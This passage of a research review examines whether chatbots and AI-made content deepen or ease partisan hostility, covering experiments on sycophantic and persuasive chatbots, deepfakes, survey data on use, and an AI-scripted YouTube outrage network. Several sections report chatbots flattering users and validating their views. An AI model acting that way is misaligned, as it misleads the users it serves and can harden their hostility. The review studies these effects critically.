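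Iyer notes that the researchers attribute these effects partly to the sycophantic answers being less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. Answers about politics could leave out the same things. If someone asks whether she was right to stop speaking to an uncle over his vote, the answer might discuss her values but not why he voted as he did.

This evidence is indirect because a quarrel involves one known person, whereas people form their feelings about a party over many years and from many sources. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that an earlier version of the work compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed not to be, which does not show how people would have behaved without AI. The non-sycophantic chatbot may account for part of the gap by making people more conciliatory.

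### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) measured feelings toward opponents among 527 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant argued about a disputed issue, such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling. In the AI groups, 469 people imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party, played by GPT-5.1, and argued against whatever the acquaintance said. The other 58 people wrote an essay alone. Some participants in each group had to argue for their own view and others against it.

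The researchers asked participants to rate people who agreed with them on the issue and people who disagreed, and tracked the gap between the two ratings. This is like measuring affective polarization, but between opinion groups instead of parties.

The gap shrank more among people who argued for their own view with the chatbot than among those who argued against it (d = 0.21). This doesn't show that using AI to rehearse one's own opinions makes people more tolerant, because the chatbot always took the opposite side. People who defended their own view spent about 16 minutes hearing the case against it, while those who argued against their own view heard a fluent chatbot defend what they believed. The second group is the closest match to users of an agreeable partisan chatbot.

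Hearing a chatbot back their opinion did not make these people more hostile to the other side. Their gap shrank less, and the result did not differ significantly from that of people who wrote the same kind of argument alone. This is weak evidence against premise 4, because the essay groups were small and having to argue for the other side might have softened people's feelings enough to hide some harm from the chatbot's agreement. In addition, about 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own view did not do so.

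One result does suggest harm. People who argued against their own view with the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.53). The researchers think that a knowledgeable chatbot backing their true opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. In both this experiment and the one on personal quarrels, agreement from an AI seems to have made people less interested in other people's perspectives.

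Opinions and feelings also changed largely separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes in opinion on the issue could explain only 15% of the extra fall in polarization among people who argued for their own view. If the same is true when polarization rises, an agreeable chatbot that makes someone's position on gun control 2.68 points more extreme may add very little to their dislike of the other party.

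Two weeks later, 350 of the 527 participants completed a second session on new issues, such as the war in Ukraine and expanding the Supreme Court. By the start of that session, the earlier reduction had disappeared. But the researchers asked about people on each side of the new issue, so they could not tell whether warmer feelings toward opponents on the first issue had lasted. People who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher than before on a scale of how readily they take other people's perspectives. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers recommend testing it in a larger sample.

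### The tone of Reddit comments

People also use AI to write the posts that others read. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines this in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and from the same six months a year earlier. They tested whether comments changed more around the launch than around the same date in 2021.

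The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. After the launch, liberal users' comments moved about 0.003 further left and conservative users' comments about 0.003 further right. Most comments score very close to zero, so the researchers equate this change with moving a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

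Hostility fell over the same period by 0.004 from an average of 0.504, and toxicity fell by 0.002 from an average of 0.173, each a drop of about 1%. The researchers found no notable change in anger, fear, surprise or sadness.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shift toward the extremes to sycophancy. Comments that a detector judged likely to be AI-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they replied to. Since people mostly reply to others on their own side, this strengthened both camps, though it softened disagreement in replies to opponents. Hostility fell more broadly, including in comments the detector judged to be human, so Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have made the whole forum more civil.

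This explanation is uncertain because it depends on a detector that gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a person, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers also labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted, so that share is not an estimate of how many comments people wrote with AI. Results for the whole forum do not depend on that cut-off, but other events could have contributed to them. The 2022 midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and there were no midterms the previous year. Wang and colleagues found that the election did not explain the ideological shift, but a calmer mood after the vote could still explain part of the fall in hostility.

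The paper calls the fall in hostility a decline in affective polarization, but it measures the tone of comments, not how the commenters feel. Someone who detests Democrats can have ChatGPT polish a reply and post something courteous without disliking them any less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text cannot show whether users' underlying attitudes changed. Tone could still affect readers, as the experiment on X showed, but a 1% change in average hostility is far smaller than the cut in hostile posts in that experiment.

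### Partisan images, video and deepfakes

There is only weak evidence that images and video stir up more feeling than text. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) presented material as an AI-generated video, a long text with or without AI images, or a short text. The video affected people's emotions and policy preferences no more than the long text without images did.

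Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, can damage a politician's reputation. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fabricated material about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially harmed the politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but fake text did not. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people, which found damage even when viewers recognized that the video was fake.

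In *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, an early experiment with 278 people, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues found that a deepfake made viewers like a politician less but left their overall attitude toward the politician's party about the same. The experiments on feeds suggest a change of only one or two points, which this sample was too small to detect.

Deepfakes may also make it easier to ignore real evidence against one's own side. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a test in which people tried to tell real clips from fake ones. Partisans were more likely to call a real clip fake when it made a politician from their own party look bad. People may feel colder toward the other side if they believe its scandals but dismiss their own party's, although the test did not measure such feelings.

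The experiment most directly about affective polarization comes from India. In *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025), Neyazi, Tan and Kuru had 1,627 people read a news story about the growing use of deepfakes in the 2024 national election campaigns. Reading that the other side was using them did not polarize people's attitudes toward coalitions, parties or leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke likewise found that more than 7,600 Americans did not rate a party significantly lower for using AI to deceive voters.

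Both results concern news about AI tactics. Participants in the Indian experiment did not watch the deepfakes, so the experiment shows only that hearing about an opponent's methods has little effect. Watching a fake video of a rival leader insulting one's religion might have a larger effect.

Hostile AI images do circulate on social media. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed AI images about the 2024 US election on Instagram. Democratic-leaning users mostly used them to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users more often attacked the other. In *Generative artificial intelligence, misinformation and political polarization*, Kelani and Lepadatu (2026) found emotional and antagonistic comments under election deepfakes on X. Neither team measured how the images affected viewers, and the commenters may have been angry before seeing them.

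### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test of premise 4 would need to run for weeks and use hostile content that an AI writes at each participant's request. One group of partisans would get AI content fitted to their own grievances, a second would read the same amount of hostile material written by people, and a third would keep their usual media diet. All would rate both parties on a feeling thermometer before the test, right after it and some months later. The comparison with human writers matters most, because AI content may replace equally hostile posts by people.

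The test would need many participants. Lira Luttges and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 points in out-party ratings. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups requires about 1,570 people in each. If people's first ratings correlate with their later ones at 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings would reduce this to about 560. Detecting a 1-point difference between AI and human content would take four times as many people. Many partisans already rate the other party at zero, so the researchers would also need a measure that can register further hostility, such as the nastiness game.

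Several experiments contain part of this design:

| Experiment | Who wrote the content | Did it support the person's side? | Length | Outcome closest to hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | AI | Yes, in the sycophantic groups | One conversation | Extremity and certainty of opinions |
| Kim and colleagues | AI | Yes, in one of the groups | One conversation | Warmth toward both parties |
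| Zhu and colleagues | AI | Yes, for people arguing against their own view | Two sessions, two weeks apart | Ratings of people on each side of an issue |
| Velez and colleagues | AI | No | Eight weeks | Opinion on basic income |
| Piccardi and colleagues | People | Yes, in the group with more hostile posts | One week | Warmth toward the other party |

None of these studies compares hostile AI content with human-made content over repeated use. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues used the most similar reading material, and the 2.48-point fall in warmth toward the other side that it found is the best available guess at what hostile AI content might do.

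One reason for the gap is ethical, since filling it would require researchers to spend weeks trying to make people dislike their fellow citizens. A safer study would recruit people who already ask chatbots for partisan attacks and have the chatbot answer a random half of them more calmly. If that half came to feel warmer toward the other party while the rest did not, it would be good evidence that hostile AI content had been sustaining their dislike.

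## Can AI conversation make partisans less hostile?

Researchers face ethical limits on testing whether AI can turn partisans against each other, but they can freely test whether it can make them less hostile. Several teams have had people talk with chatbots designed to make them warmer toward the other side or more moderate in their opinions. Warmth often rises within minutes, but in the experiments that measured it again a week or a month later, little of the gain was left.

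### Talking to a simulated opponent

Psychologists have long found that friendly contact between groups reduces prejudice, though they still debate how strong the evidence is. Partisans tend to avoid such contact, so Lira Luttges and colleagues replaced the human opponent with a chatbot that plays a typical member of the other party. They studied this "synthetic contact" in five studies with 3,960 American partisans.

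The first experiment tested whether people mind talking to a chatbot less than talking to a person. In a series of choices, 608 partisans picked between a three-minute conversation about immigration with the other side and some number of minutes spent reflecting on their own death. Half were offered a live human as the conversation partner, and half an AI. The software adjusted the minutes until both options seemed equally unpleasant. On average, three minutes with a human opponent was as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with the chatbot was as bad as 5.06. A minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents produced most of that difference. The medians were 3.38 minutes for the human and 3.00 for the chatbot, so the typical partisan found the two almost equally unpleasant.

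The 4.3-point rise in warmth comes from a study in which 500 Democrats and Republicans talked with GPT-4o for ten minutes to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy. About half became warmer, and most of the rest did not change. The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Two experiments with control groups make that explanation less likely. In one, 679 Democrats talked with a Republican chatbot, debated cats and dogs with an equally polite chatbot, or played the video game Space Invaders. Those who talked with the Republican chatbot then rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. Chatting with an AI or passing the time pleasantly can't account for that 12-point difference. But the Republican chatbot group ended up with only 198 people, compared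 with 244 and 237 in the others. If more people dropped out of that group, and the people who dropped out were those who most disliked Republicans, the effect would look bigger than it was.

The other experiment is more reliable on this point because the researchers accounted for each person's first rating. They had 1,104 Democrats talk for five minutes with either the Republican chatbot or the cats-and-dogs one. Warmth toward Republicans was 9.75 points higher among those who talked with the Republican chatbot. It is not clear why both effects are more than twice the original 4.3 points. Both experiments recruited only Democrats, and the second screened out people with weak political views.

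Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether the conversations changed behavior. After five minutes with an opposing chatbot or the cats-and-dogs one, 1,069 partisans chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and then had to do what they had chosen. The conversation was chosen by 67% of those who had talked with the opposing chatbot and 61% of the others. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero, and the result is weak evidence of what people would choose if the alternative were watching television.

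### How a chatbot with the wrong views corrected people's beliefs

Both chatbots were more extreme than the partisans they represented. When the researchers asked them the six questions about environmentally friendly products, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on the five-point scale, compared with an average of 3.73 among real Republicans. The Democratic chatbot scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 among real Democrats.

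The chatbots still made people's beliefs more accurate, because most people started out further from the truth than the chatbots. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.68 points on average, while the Republican chatbot was off by 0.65. After the conversation, Democrats' error shrank by 0.63 points.

Republicans' guesses about Democrats averaged 3.96, closer to the true 4.15 than the Democratic chatbot was. But some Republicans guessed far too low and others too high, with a typical individual error of about 0.70 points. The chatbot was off by only 0.43, so it could still help many of them. Their error shrank by 0.16 points.

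Synthetic contact would do harm if a chatbot that exaggerates gave a distorted picture of the other party to someone who already had an accurate one. The researchers suggest calibrating the chatbots against real survey data.

People seem to have warmed partly because the chatbots corrected their beliefs. When an LLM scored all the conversations, the opposing chatbots stood out much more for what they said than for how kindly they said it. About 46% of their messages contradicted a stereotype of the party, and very few confirmed one. In one experiment, the cats-and-dogs chatbot was more empathetic than the opposing one. Among Democrats, those whose beliefs improved most also warmed most.

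Among Republicans, however, there was no such link, although they warmed by about 3.5 points, so something else must have warmed them. The researchers suggest that talking to a machine removes the fear of being judged, which might explain why talking politics with a chatbot helped when arguments between human partisans in Santoro and Broockman's experiments had not. Another possible reason is that the researchers asked people to find out what the other party thinks, which is less stressful than trying to win an argument.

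### Agreement from the other party, disagreement from one's own

A Democrat who talks politics with a Republican expects disagreement and usually gets it, so researchers can't tell whether the Republican's party or opinions affected her feelings. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues varied their chatbot's party and stance independently, which made four kinds of conversation, each with up to four exchanges.

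The table shows the difference in affective polarization between each group and the people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. The researchers surveyed 1,627 of the 1,983 participants again at least four weeks later.

| Chatbot | Right after the conversation | At least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 points | −1.23 points |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 points | −0.63 points |
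| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 points | −1.75 points |

None of the later differences is statistically significant. The immediate result for the other-party chatbot that disagreed with participants is also shaky, because it disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly noticed whether the chatbot agreed with them. The researchers think the chatbot's instructions to stay civil may explain part of the result.

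Kim and colleagues compared the other chatbots with one that shares the participant's party and agrees with them, because most people discuss politics with like-minded members of their own party. This chatbot is also the closest thing in the experiment to an agreeable partisan assistant. Every participant used a political chatbot, so the experiment can show that agreeable AI leaves people more polarized than the alternatives, but not that it makes them more polarized than they would have been without it. Suppose the agreeing chatbot raised polarization by 3 points and the disagreeing chatbot from the other party had no effect. The table would list the disagreeing chatbot's effect relative to the agreeing one as −3, the same as if the agreeing chatbot had no effect and the disagreeing one lowered polarization by 3 points.

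A polarization score can fall because people like the other party more or because they like their own less, and the first matters more for reducing hostility. The chatbot that shared people's party but disagreed with them lowered scores mostly in the second way. It improved their feelings toward the other party by only about 0.8 points, calculated by subtraction. This small gain suggests that whether an own-party chatbot flatters or challenges someone has little immediate effect on how they feel about the other side.

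The own-party approach was also less reliable. It worked for Democrats but had no measurable effect on Republicans, and it worked only on non-economic issues. Agreement from the other party worked for both parties and on all kinds of topics. Neither approach changed support for political violence or undemocratic tactics, which was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### Arguing people toward the middle

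A chatbot can also try to change people's opinions directly. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two trials with American adults, excluding anyone who already held the middle position. In the first, 811 people rated on a seven-point scale how much the United States should support Ukraine, then chatted with GPT-4o for six minutes. For half, the chatbot had instructions and fact-checked arguments to move them to the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level.

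The other half got a chatbot that Walter calls neutral, but it was instructed to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident. That makes it sycophantic, so the trial compares persuasion with flattery. The flattery doesn't seem to have changed opinions much. In that group, the gap between liberals and conservatives went from 1.80 points to 1.84. In the group with the persuasive chatbot, it shrank from 1.86 to 1.58.

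Walter reports the effect as a fall in polarization of about 20 percentage points. On the scale, the persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the validating one did. About a third of the persuasive chatbot's users moved toward the middle, compared with 9% in the other group, and most people in both groups did not move. The effect remained a month later, in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

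The lasting change in opinions did not come with warmer feelings toward opponents. Right after the conversation, users of the persuasive and agreeable chatbots felt equally warm toward people with very different views on Ukraine and were equally likely to think that such people shared their moral values. Users of the persuasive chatbot did, however, report understanding their opponents better. The equal warmth is also mildly reassuring about agreeable AI, since six minutes of validation left people no colder toward opponents than six minutes of hearing the case for a middle position.

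The second trial, on immigration, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a written list of the same arguments. Walter measured how far people moved toward the middle of the seven-point scale. Readers of the list moved 0.24 points, people who talked to the AI 0.14, and people who talked to a human 0.10. The last change could be due to chance, as could the differences between the three groups, and the trial had no untreated group for comparison. Talking to the AI therefore did no better at moderating opinions than reading the list.

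The AI did slightly better on feelings. People who talked to it became 2.9 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to say that their opponents shared their moral values. Their warmth toward opponents also rose, but not by a statistically reliable amount. Walter then gave everyone a dollar to split with someone who disagreed with them about immigration, and all three groups gave away between 20 and 25 cents on average. As in the nastiness game by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, people gave kinder survey answers but did not treat their opponents any better.

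### The chatbot's manners

Tone seems to decide whether a counter-argument also affects feelings. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, 1,035 Americans discussed one of four issues, such as gun regulation or the budget deficit, with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers picked the issue on which each person held the most extreme view, and had the chatbot argue against it in one of several styles:

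- **Unreceptive:** firm and direct, without the phrases that signal openness to another view.
- **Receptive:** the same kind of counter-arguments, but with hedges and acknowledgement of the person's points.
- **Receptive and listening:** receptive, and ending each message with the kind of question an attentive listener asks.

A control group chatted about their experience with firefighters.

Opinions became less extreme whether the chatbot was unreceptive (d = 0.28 compared with the control group) or listened (d = 0.27). The chatbot's style did affect how people felt about those who disagreed with them. People who talked with the listening chatbot felt warmer toward them than the control group did (d = 0.23), and warmer still compared with people who had talked with the unreceptive chatbot (d = 0.55). The second difference is larger because the unreceptive chatbot seems to have made people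 colder than the control conversation, a chat about firefighters, did. The receptive chatbot that asked no questions, tested only in the first experiment, did no better than the control.

The unreceptive chatbot made people more hostile by contradicting them bluntly, and it is the clearest sign in these experiments that an AI can have this effect. A study that measured only opinions would have counted this chatbot as a success, because people's opinions softened even as their feelings worsened. The result fits Velez and Liu's earlier finding that insulting arguments harden people's positions, although here positions did not harden.

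People also treated the chatbot somewhat like a person, using more receptive language when it did, even though the researchers had told them it was an AI. The habit did not carry over when they then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic. But people who had used the receptive chatbot were more willing to talk with a human who disagreed with them than those who had used the unreceptive one (d = 0.29). Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the conversation, so it is unknown how long these effects lasted.

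### Stories instead of conversation

In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students listened to five civic stories written by AI, without conversing with it, and their attitudes toward political opponents became more favourable. Some students heard versions with more descriptive and emotive language, which made no further difference. Students who identified emotionally with the characters from the other side changed their attitudes more.

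This is weaker evidence than the chatbot experiments. The researchers randomized only the extra emotive language, which had no effect. Students who warmed to the characters may have been ready to warm to the other party anyway. The result still suggests that a story can have some of the effect of a conversation by giving people an opponent they can sympathize with.

### What produces the change

Researchers offer four explanations for why AI content can reduce polarization: it corrects false beliefs, surprises people, makes them feel heard, or persuades them. The experiments partly support each explanation, though for different outcomes.

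| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected beliefs | Democrats who learned more about Republicans warmed more (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Republicans warmed without any such link |
| Surprise | An opponent who agreed had the largest effect (Kim and colleagues) | Nearly all effects faded within a month |
| Feeling heard | Only the listening chatbot warmed feelings (Hruschka and Appel) | No follow-up |
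| Persuasion | Opinions stayed more moderate for a month (Walter) | Warmth toward opponents did not change |

A Republican chatbot that cares about the environment tells many Democrats something new about Republicans and also surprises them, and neither team's experiment separates the effect of correcting beliefs from the effect of surprise. Separating them would require a chatbot that corrects a false belief without surprising anyone, which is hard to imagine because people are usually surprised to learn that they were wrong.

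Friendliness seemed to matter in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, which compared a considerate chatbot with a blunt one. It seemed not to matter in those of Lira Luttges and colleagues, but they compared polite chatbots with other polite chatbots, so politeness could not explain much of the difference. The simplest reading is that rudeness can spoil a conversation, but courtesy alone is not enough to change how people see their opponents.

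A chatbot that persuaded everyone to adopt centrist views would probably not make them much fonder of each other. Walter's chatbots changed opinions but mostly did not change feelings, and those of Kim and colleagues did the opposite. Changes in opinion also explained little of the change in feelings in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

### Why warmth fades faster than opinions

The effect of the five-minute conversation with a Republican chatbot is the best-documented case of fading. When 924 of the 1,104 Democrats returned a week later, the 9.75-point gain had shrunk to about 1 point (from d = 0.46 to d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. Many of these people rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages unreliable, so the researchers also compared how people ranked relative to one another. By that measure, about a fifth of the effect remained.

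They then pooled these results with a one-week follow-up of the Space Invaders experiment and found a small lasting effect of d = 0.12. The effect was larger, at 0.26, among the more extreme half of partisans, whom such programmes most need to reach. However, the researchers' preplanned test showed no reliable difference between more and less extreme partisans.

Some of the fading may not be a loss of real warmth. Kim and colleagues point out that ratings given right after a conversation may partly reflect how people feel in the moment, and they treat their immediate effects as upper limits. A five-minute chat also competes with years of news, arguments and jokes about the other party, and people keep hearing these after the chat ends.

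An opinion about aid to Ukraine faces less of this pressure. Someone who has learned a new fact can still use it a month later. Walter found that people who said they had learned something new moved further toward the middle, especially if they trusted the source. The month-long effect also fits experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which more than a third of a chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month.

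In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, their warmth toward that party rose by 4.27 points, of which 0.48 points (11%) remained at the follow-up. They also came to see the other party's position as 11.3 points closer to their own, and 4.56 points (40%) of that shift remained. People whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them came to see their party as further from their own views, and 73% of that shift remained. Only this last effect was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that people remember what they learned about the parties' positions longer than they keep the accompanying feelings. If so, correcting beliefs is not enough to sustain warmth.

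Repeating the conversations is the obvious remedy, and chatbots make that easy, but nobody has tested whether repeated synthetic contact produces lasting warmth. A simple calculation shows why it might not. Suppose a weekly conversation always adds 9.75 points and 11% of the accumulated warmth survives each week. After a few months, people would be about 11 points warmer right after each conversation and about 1 point warmer just before the next, so the gains would hardly build up. *Why Depolarization is Hard* similarly found that repeated doses of other treatments did not produce much more lasting change. Daily conversations might do better, but people may not want them.

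### Conversations that people did not choose

In all of these experiments, researchers paid participants and decided whom or what they would talk to. Outside a study, people can close the window or ask for something more pleasant. Kim and colleagues list this among their main limitations, and their data support the concern. Participants whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them were more satisfied, more willing to have similar discussions in future, and more trusting of AI afterwards than those in the other three groups. Those groups included people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party, the version that reduced polarization most.

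Walter's participants also enjoyed and trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one. Enjoyment did not predict whether people changed their minds, so a chatbot could be effective and still lose users.

How the chatbot behaves can narrow the gap. People were far more willing to talk again with a chatbot that listened than with an unreceptive one (d = 1.35), although both had argued against the view they felt most strongly about. But Hruschka and Appel did not offer participants a chatbot that simply agreed with them, an option real users always have.

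## How much partisan AI content will people take in, and who will supply it?

Premise 5 is that, outside the laboratory, people will take in a great deal of hostile AI content in place of something less hostile. So far, few Americans regularly ask chatbots about politics, and the companies behind the leading chatbots have commercial reasons to keep them moderate. The clearest source of hostile AI content is ordinary video feeds, where viewers see it without asking for it.

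### How many people ask AI about politics

Tameez notes that surveys have found that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center, and the high one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked.

In Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), 8% of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. The share is higher when the question covers politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of 1,000 adults surveyed in April said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

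*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown because Pew asked how often people get news this way. In August 2026, 3% of adults did so often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. Voters' plans were similar. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of voters surveyed in May expected to ask chatbots for political information, while 68% said they were likely to use news articles to learn about candidates.

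| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Haner | Often get news from chatbots | 3% |
| Van Green | Are using chatbots for 2026 election information | 8% |
| Haner | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Haner | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 35% |
| Verasight | Use chatbots at all to inform themselves about politics | Up to 44% |

The higher figures may include people who asked ChatGPT a single question, such as when the polls close, but only regular use is likely to affect how someone feels about the other party. By that standard, the audience is between 3% and 15% of adults, and it is growing, with the 15% figure up from 9% a year earlier.

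People who use chatbots a lot mostly use them for things other than news. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% used them daily in February 2026, eight times the share who often got news from them. Most people also pay little attention to politics in any medium. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and public opinion, predicts that they will still pay little attention when AI is widespread, and that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them.

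Surveys about chatbots miss the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which are a large source of exposure. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. The summaries reach people who would never ask a chatbot about a candidate. But someone who searches for a senator's voting record is unlikely to get an attack on the senator's party unless the search engine's owner wants to supply one.

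### Would people choose an AI on their own side?

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, as participants did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

This doesn't mean that many people will look for a Republican or Democratic chatbot. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. A user who wants a fair assistant may therefore settle on whichever one agrees with them, without choosing a partisan product. The demand would then put pressure on mainstream companies to make their chatbots more agreeable.

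News readers' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that people want only their own side. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed the registered users of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks. The newspaper covered both sides on economics, globalization and the environment. When it published more articles that went against a reader's leaning, the reader read more of them, at least one for one. But the newspaper markets itself as independent and attracts readers who want that. Yan and Miller also cite an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which participants tended to return to their preferred media after the study ended.

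Many people are wary of political advice from any chatbot. In the Verasight survey, 63% said they were not comfortable using one to help decide how to vote in the midterms.

### The commercial case for moderate chatbots

The philosopher Dan Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews both argued in early 2026 that chatbots will bring people's views closer together. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, compares them to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts. With only three competitors, each did best by seeking the widest audience, so they all offered much the same view of the world. Social media instead tailored a feed to each user. Matthews thinks that LLMs are more like the networks, because companies train them on similar text and they answer everyone in much the same way until a user gives them context.

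Williams adds a reason to expect this to last. Roper (2026) quotes him in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* as saying that the goal of making huge profits from expert-level AI "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content". Legal and reputational risks also discourage such systems. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) argues that law firms and banks will pay for a model only if it weighs evidence well, and that it is hard to make a model biased about politics without making it worse at everything else. A social media company, by contrast, loses nothing if a false post holds people's attention.

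Some evidence supports the convergence. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or the rival chatbot Perplexity to check a fact. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. When accessed through its developer interface, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has often complained about its answers, so the result suggests that an owner's politics don't easily carry over to a model.

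Both men hedge their claims. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to the news site Hvylya, and says it rests mainly on his own use of LLMs. Matthews is most worried about sycophancy, which could lead a chatbot to support one user's delusions while giving everyone else sensible answers. He suspects this happens to a minority of users after long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to fix it.

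The argument also depends on who is paying. Vox points out that an AI company losing the competition for business customers could turn to consumers and make its chatbot as flattering as possible to keep them engaged. Such a company would have little reason to preserve its model's ability to do professional work, such as summarizing case law.

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot informs only the people who ask it questions. Someone can use the same model to script an outrage video, which reaches viewers who never asked for it. Vox makes this point about people who absorb political information passively, who are arguably the majority. The accuracy argument is therefore a good reason to expect moderate answers from the leading chatbots, but it gives little reason to expect AI content overall to be moderate.

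### Openly partisan chatbots

Some companies that serve one political side sell their own chatbots. In autumn 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Five were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama), and two came from conservative social media companies (Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search). The researchers asked each question three times in separate chats and used the most common answer.

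Arya was clearly partisan. It scored in the most right-wing category of Pew's political quiz and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the other quiz. One quiz question asks for a rating of each party from 0 to 100, much like a feeling thermometer. Nearly every other chatbot rated both parties at 50 or didn't answer. Arya rated Republicans at 70 and Democrats at 20, almost exactly how the average American partisan rated their own party and the other one in 2024.

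Truth Search was partisan mainly in its sources. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers scored left of centre on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity's system, and Brookings found little sign that Truth Social had retrained it. Grok scored further right on one quiz than in earlier tests, but the other quiz still placed it among "establishment" liberals.

These results partly support the claim that political bias is hard to add without damaging the model. Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions and often garbled its words, returning "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". But Arya may have done poorly because Gab has less skill or money than its rivals, and models have improved since. Users who want a chatbot that shares their dislike of Democrats may also tolerate some garbled words.

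Apart from that one rating question, the quizzes measured political positions. The researchers asked every question in a new chat, so the quizzes could not show how hostile Arya becomes over weeks of conversation with someone who agrees with it.

### Outrage made with AI for ordinary feeds

The largest documented supply of hostile AI content doesn't depend on people using chatbots. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani 2026), a report for the news outlet Semafor, traced a network of about a dozen YouTube channels. On each channel, an actor who appeared to be an ordinary citizen criticized Democratic politicians such as New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The actors read scripts that AI seemed to have written or helped to write, and seven of the channels used the same phrase about "the part that should stop you cold". The video titles were often false. For example, a video headlined "Mamdani Panics"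 contained nothing about the mayor panicking.

The network drew more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments in a few months. Researchers at the company Riddance AI, who tracked the network, think most of the commenters were probably real people.

The motive seems to have been advertising revenue. Tani linked the network to a company called Virelox Media, whose founder had earlier built an audience with stock-picking videos. The company says it has a team of more than 50 people, does not work for campaigns and takes no political sponsorship. The channels may have chosen their politics according to what drew viewers. One actor first hosted a channel attacking Donald Trump, which stopped posting in May as fewer of its videos became popular. A few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel attacking Democrats. Virelox denies any connection with that second channel.

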